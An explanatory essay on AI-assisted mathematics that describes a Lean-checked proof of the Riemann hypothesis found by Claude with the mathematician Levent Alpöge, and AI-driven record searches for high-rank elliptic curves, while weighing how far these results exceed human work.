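The Riemann hypothesis concerns prime numbers, which are divisible only by 1 and themselves. There are 25 primes below 100, and they become rarer as numbers get larger. Mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many primes lie below any given number, and the hypothesis implies a tight limit on the estimate's error. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and for 167 years nobody could prove it.

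On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after dozens of people had compiled it and several independent programs had checked it, the maintainers of Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

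The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis shows that the best human work was not at the limit of what mathematics allowed. It also answers the objection that AI had been solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that people had named this problem in advance, more than any other, as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Yudkowsky added that only a week earlier, forecasters had still expected a proof around 2035.

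It is harder to say how far the proof goes beyond human work. A theorem is either proved or not, so the result gives no measure of the gap, and people might have found a proof in ten years or in two hundred. Claude also worked with Alpöge, who, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), steered the search from a simpler problem towards a setting where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Nobody has measured what either would have achieved alone.

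The proof's length suggests one kind of gap. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Someone who read 20 pages a day would need 34 years to finish. But the length may reflect how Claude and Alpöge found the proof more than how hard the theorem is, since a shortened version in Lean followed within five days. Rubinstein (2026) wrote a 265-page guide for human readers, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, with the help of three AI systems. So far the guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but does not fully prove any of them.

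The evidence on Lerchner's suggestion is mixed too. Torres cites a number theorist who says the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, which sounds like recombination on an enormous scale. However, the Lean and Mathlib communities expect the proof to contain new ideas. Nobody can say how new those ideas are until people can follow the proof.

### The rank of elliptic curves

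The search for unusual elliptic curves went differently. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and mathematicians want solutions in which x and y are whole numbers or fractions. For y² = x³ − 2, one solution is x = 3, y = 5. The line that just touches the curve at that point meets it again at another solution, x = 1.29, y = 0.383, and repeating such steps produces infinitely many. The rank of a curve is the number of independent starting points needed to reach all its solutions, apart from a limited number of special ones. This curve has rank 1.

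High ranks are very rare. The Harvard mathematician Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun found one of rank at least 29 in 2024. When AI joined the search, Claude beat the record within days, according to Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve*. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Alpöge and the engineer Ava Howell announced curves of rank at least 30 and 31 in August 2026, and that searchers had found three of rank at least 32 by November. One participant estimates that he and others had looked through about 10 billion billion curves.

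Rank is a misleading unit for progress, and it makes a rise from 29 to 32 look small beside a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The record had risen by only one in the 18 years before 2024, then rose by three in about three months. Each step is also much harder than the last, since searchers have found thousands of curves of rank at least 30 or 31. If every further step made curves a thousand times rarer, a search a million times as large would add only two to the record.

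All the record curves come from a technique that Elkies introduced in 2006, which slices a certain surface in the right way. Samuel Li, an engineer and amateur number theorist, has since found several other suitable surfaces, but the method is the same. Speed and numbers, two of computers' advantages over people, were enough to push an old idea a little further. Lewis Combes, who helped find one of the rank-32 curves, had half expected a new record every week after August, because he thought someone might have a secret method for reaching arbitrarily high ranks. He now sees no hint that any person or machine has one.

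Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit, so the stalled record can't show that AI is close to a ceiling. A limit might be near 32, in which case even a perfect mathematician could add little. If there is no limit, one new idea could raise the record by any amount.
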